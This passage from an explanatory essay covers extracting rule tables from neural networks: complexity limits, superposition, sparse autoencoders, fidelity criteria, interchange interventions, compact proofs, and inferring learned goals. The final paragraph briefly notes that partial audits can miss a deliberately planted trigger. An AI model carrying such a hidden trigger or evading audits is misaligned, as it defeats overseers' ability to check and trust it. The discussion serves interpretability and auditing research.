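Checking a finished rule can be just as difficult. Wurm's proof turns logic puzzles into networks. For the puzzle "*a* or *b* is on, and *a* or *b* is off", a network can have one unit for each half, with activation 1 if that half is true and 0 if it isn't. The output unit adds the two activations, subtracts 1, and replaces any negative result with 0. Turning *a* on and *b* off makes both halves true, so the output is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. This solves the puzzle and refutes the rule "the output is always below 1".

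For a puzzle with no solution, the same construction gives a network that obeys the rule. With a fast program for checking rules, we could therefore find out whether any such puzzle has a solution, however large it is. Wurm shows that checking is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks and for networks with on/off units. The "co" means that failures are easy to confirm. Anyone who has an input that breaks the rule can prove it by running the network once, as with "25.net" and Weiss and colleagues' network for email addresses. There may be no such short proof that a rule holds.

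These results concern the worst case. If the experts are right, nobody will write a program that quickly finds the shortest table, or quickly checks any rule, for every possible network. But the networks people train may be easier than the ones in the proofs. For example, a single sum proves the M-of-N rule for the majority unit, because when exactly 11 inputs are on, the total is 11. The results also don't rule out finding a table somewhat longer than the shortest one, or testing a rule on random inputs and reporting how often it held.

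Some difficulties come from a particular method and not from the problem itself. *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data* (Holena, 2005) considers rules such as "if the pressure is high, then the risk is high", where "high" can be partly true. All the existing methods he discusses need a network built specially for the purpose. Holena outlines an algorithm for ordinary multilayer networks, but parts of it take doubly exponential time (growth like 2 to the power of 2^*n*, which is about 4.3 billion for *n* = 5 and 18 billion billion for *n* = 6). He concludes that the algorithm is impractical without simplification, which leaves open whether someone could find a better one.

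### Conditions without names

So far, the inputs have had fixed meanings. In a language model, the conditions of most rules would have to refer to internal features, and a single unit can contribute to several of them. Researchers call this superposition. It lets a layer represent more features than it has units. Here is how two units could represent three features:

| Active feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
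|---|---|---|
| Canadian city | 1 | 0 |
| Nurse | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Web address | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can measure a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the number in that feature's row and adding the results. If only "nurse" is active, the measurement for "nurse" is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The other two measurements are both −0.5, which a ReLU unit would turn into 0. If a text mentions both a nurse and a Canadian city, the two units' activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and each feature measures only 0.5. So the arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

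A table with one entry for each unit would be misleading. The condition "if unit 1 is negative" covers both nurses and web addresses, which are unrelated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles because researchers can't observe them directly and have to infer them. Sparse autoencoders are one way to infer features. But different parts of a network may use the same activations in different ways, so there may be no single list of features that suits every rule.

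A feature that researchers have isolated may still not match any human concept. Suppose a feature is active on 90 mentions of nurses in a sample and on 60 mentions of babysitters, flight attendants and characters in certain novels. The label "nurse" is right for only 60 per cent of these activations, and a rule that uses it will be wrong whenever the other 40 per cent matter. "Person in a caring role" might fit better, or the feature might follow a pattern in the training text that English has no word for.

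Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a network learns when it generalises. They argue that without it, explaining networks by their internal mechanisms would be intractable. Much of the field takes this for granted, but they state it openly as a conjecture. It also allows for people to learn new concepts, which Ayonrinde proposes in a related paper. An entry that nobody can understand today might become understandable once someone has studied enough examples and coined a word for it.

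### Whether a tidier description exists

Sceptics can object that the conjecture is too ambitious. People want an explanation that is short, complete and in ordinary words. If a network is hard to describe because it contains a lot of information, changing the notation won't reduce the amount of information.

Twenty on/off inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so there are 2^1,048,576 ways to assign a yes or no to every combination. In any language, fewer than 2^1,000,001 descriptions have at most a million binary digits. All but a tiny fraction of these assignments therefore have no description much shorter than a complete list of the answers.

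Trained networks, however, are not random assignments. A network can do well on new data only if the data contain regularities and it has learned some of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define structure as what makes a system's description shorter than a record of its behaviour. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long list of measurements of a pendulum. They add that a short description need not be illuminating, since compressing a file doesn't make it easier to understand. Ann's four weights are a very short description of what the network does, but most people would still prefer the sentence about Fridays.

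Some trained networks can be described much more briefly than others. Nanda and colleagues replaced roughly 230,000 weights with a line of trigonometry, while Nikankin and colleagues needed hundreds of partial rules to describe a large model's arithmetic. Facts are even harder to condense, because knowing one may not help to predict another. The Merlion's height, for example, doesn't help to predict who designed it. The sceptics are probably right that no short description of a whole language model exists. But a long description can still be useful if each entry is clear and people can search it like an encyclopedia, and some parts of the model may have short descriptions.

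### Scoring the table

According to Zhou, the usual standards for judging a table are the four that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed in a 1995 survey.

| Criterion | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of test cases that the rules classify correctly |
| Fidelity | Share of test cases on which the rules agree with the network |
| Consistency | Whether rules extracted after separate training sessions classify the test cases in the same way |
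| Comprehensibility | Number of rules, and number of conditions in each |

Zhou points out that accuracy and fidelity to the network can conflict. Suppose a network is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A table that copies it perfectly has a fidelity of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 90 per cent. If someone changes the table's rules to correct six of the network's mistakes, accuracy rises to 96 per cent and fidelity falls to 94 per cent. Several research groups, including Towell and Shavlik, had found that their rules classified new cases better than the network did. Zhou observes that they could have reached perfect fidelity only by giving up this advantage.

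He concludes that researchers had been confusing two aims: using a network to build a readable classifier, and understanding the network itself. Researchers with the first aim should ignore the rules' fidelity to the network, while those with the second should ignore accuracy and have no reason to be pleased when the rules outperform the network. A list of learned beliefs serves the second aim.

The other two criteria also need adjusting. Separate training sessions can produce networks that have learned different things, in which case their correct tables should differ. A better test is to repeat the extraction on one network, as Giordano and Razniewski did with their tables about Babylon. Counting rules and conditions doesn't measure whether a reader can understand them, which is a problem for Wilhelm and colleagues' conditionals about hidden units.

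A table with perfect fidelity on the test cases may still be wrong about other cases. Suppose a hospital tests a table on 1,000 X-rays, and the letter "R" appears in the corner of every image with a cloudy patch and no others. The rules "if there is a cloudy patch, then pneumonia" and "if there is an R, then pneumonia" give the same answer on all 1,000, so if the network follows either rule, both have a fidelity of 100 per cent. To find out which one it follows, the hospital has to test the network on an image that has just one of the two, such as an old X-ray with the letter erased.

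Erasing the letter would show whether the network relies on it in those images, but not what steps the network takes internally. An explanation that meets Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard does match those steps layer by layer, but only for a particular set of inputs. It could match every step on ordinary X-rays and still fail on unusual ones.

### Changing a step and watching the result

One way to test an internal step is to replace a unit's activation with the one it had on a different input, which researchers call an interchange intervention. Suppose a larger version of Ann's network has a middle unit that, according to the table, stands for "Friday afternoon". The table's next rule is that Ann is out if this unit is active and her bicycle is gone. We run the network on a Tuesday morning when her bicycle is gone, but give the unit the activation it had on a Friday afternoon. If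 the table is right, the output should change from "in" to "out".

Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible inputs, so there are 56 ways to copy the unit's activation from one input to another. The table predicts a changed answer in only 12 of them. In the other 44, the unit has the same activation anyway or the bicycle is there. A unit that had no effect on anything would therefore agree with the table in 44 of 56 tests, or 79 per cent. Because a table can score this well while being wrong in every test where it predicts a change, those 12 tests should be scored separately.

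If the swap doesn't change the output, the table may be wrong, or another part of the network may also represent Friday afternoons, as seems to happen with legal moves in OthelloGPT. If the output changes as predicted, that is weaker evidence for the table when the swap creates a combination of activations that no real input would produce.

Explanations that use sparse autoencoders have a further gap, because the features never add up exactly to the original activations. Researchers can estimate how much the missing part matters by replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measuring how much the model's prediction error rises. Suppose the average error is normally 2.0, but rises to 2.5 with the reconstruction and to 12.0 with the layer's activations set to zero. Zeroing the layer adds 10 points of error and the reconstruction adds only 0.5, so the autoencoder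 has recovered 9.5 of the 10 points, or 95 per cent.

That figure makes the autoencoder look better than it is, because zeroing a whole layer is a very low standard, and the last half-point of improvement may have taken most of the model's training. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) used a more demanding comparison. With an autoencoder of 16 million features inserted, GPT-4 predicted about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A rule table based on those features would omit whatever made up the difference.

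The most rigorous check is a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running a network on every input always proves such a bound, but for four numbers between 0 and 63 this takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs. Understanding how the network works may allow a shorter proof. For example, one might show that attention always favours the larger of two numbers, which requires comparing only 64² = 4,096 pairs, and then work out how much the remaining attention could change the answer.

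Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks, and varied how many numbers the networks had to compare. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee are therefore useful for judging an explanation, because a plausible but wrong explanation won't yield a good proof.

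The same technique could in principle prove that a table is faithful to its network, by using the table's answers in place of the correct ones. Gross and colleagues found that the main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which these errors all add up, so the guarantee weakens as they accumulate. Their networks were also tiny and did only one simple task. A language model would have far more of these errors, and for most of its tasks nobody could write down the correct answers.

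### Learned goals

All of this supports the claim that listing a system's learned beliefs is hard. Whether it is *the* hard part of explaining the system depends on where the system's goals came from. If the coffee robot's designers had trained it by rewarding good trips instead of writing down its ranking of pods, shop and kitchen, that ranking would be somewhere in its weights.

The robot now walks to the shop, and two explanations fit. In the first, it values a trip that ends with pods at 10 and a trip to the shop at 6, and gives a probability of 0.27 that Ann is in. If a wasted trip is worth nothing, going to her office is worth 0.27 × 10 = 2.7 on average, so the shop is better. In the second, it gives a probability of 0.9 that Ann is in but values the pods at only 5, so going to her office is worth 4.5, which is still less than 6.

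An observer who assumes the wrong goal will therefore infer the wrong belief. The observer can separate the two explanations by letting the robot know for certain that Ann is in. If it then goes to her office, it wanted the pods all along, and if it still goes to the shop, it prefers the shop. Smolin and Wilder avoided part of this problem by stating in the prompt what each bet would pay, but an auditor can't do that when trying to find out what a model pursues when nobody has specified a payoff.

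Looking inside the network only partly helps. Researchers would have to find the states that represent goals as well as beliefs, and goals raise the same problems of vocabulary, size and checking. They would also have to work out how goals and beliefs combine, because a language model has no written tree of goals and plans like a BDI agent's.

The claim is therefore reasonable for a system like the original coffee robot, which has one learned component inside a program that people wrote, but too strong for a system whose goals and ways of choosing also came from training. Even with a perfect list of such a system's beliefs, an auditor could not say why it acted, or what it would do with the same beliefs in a new situation.

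### Managing without the whole table

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, thinks that for important decisions people should avoid the problem by training a model they can read from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that an explanation that matched a network completely could replace it, and that any other explanation will sometimes mislead.

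One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS. One rule predicts that anyone with more than three previous offences will be arrested again. Such rules can still be unjust, but a defendant can read them and object.

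Her advice is persuasive for problems with a few dozen meaningful measurements. A hospital might prefer to use Alsowail and colleagues' four tumour rules directly, since they were nearly as accurate as the network. But nobody has built a readable model that can translate and write software as well as current language models do. As long as people use those models, someone will have to explain them as they are. Rudin could answer that these models shouldn't make decisions about bail or cancer, but that would limit where people use networks without helping to describe them.

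A less drastic response is to give up on completeness and list only what a particular purpose requires. Such a list is enough to meet Zerilli's standard for justifying a single decision. A hospital worried about the letter "R" needs to know only whether its network gives the same diagnosis with and without the letter, not everything the network has learned about lungs.

Wurm's methods suggest how a program could check a rule like that. To test rules that compare two inputs, he treats two copies of a network as one larger network. The hospital could give one copy an image with the letter and the other the same image without it, then search for a case where their answers differ. In the worst case this search would still take too long, but finding one such case would expose the problem, and a proof that none exists would cover even X-rays the hospital has never seen.

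A partial list is limited to the questions somebody thought to ask. The hospital might check the letter and overlook a mark left by one particular scanner, or a trigger that someone planted on purpose. Methods that search without a specific question, such as comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, can suggest some of these but miss others. A partial list is therefore safest when it states the questions asked, the kinds of input used to test the answers, and the version of the network tested.
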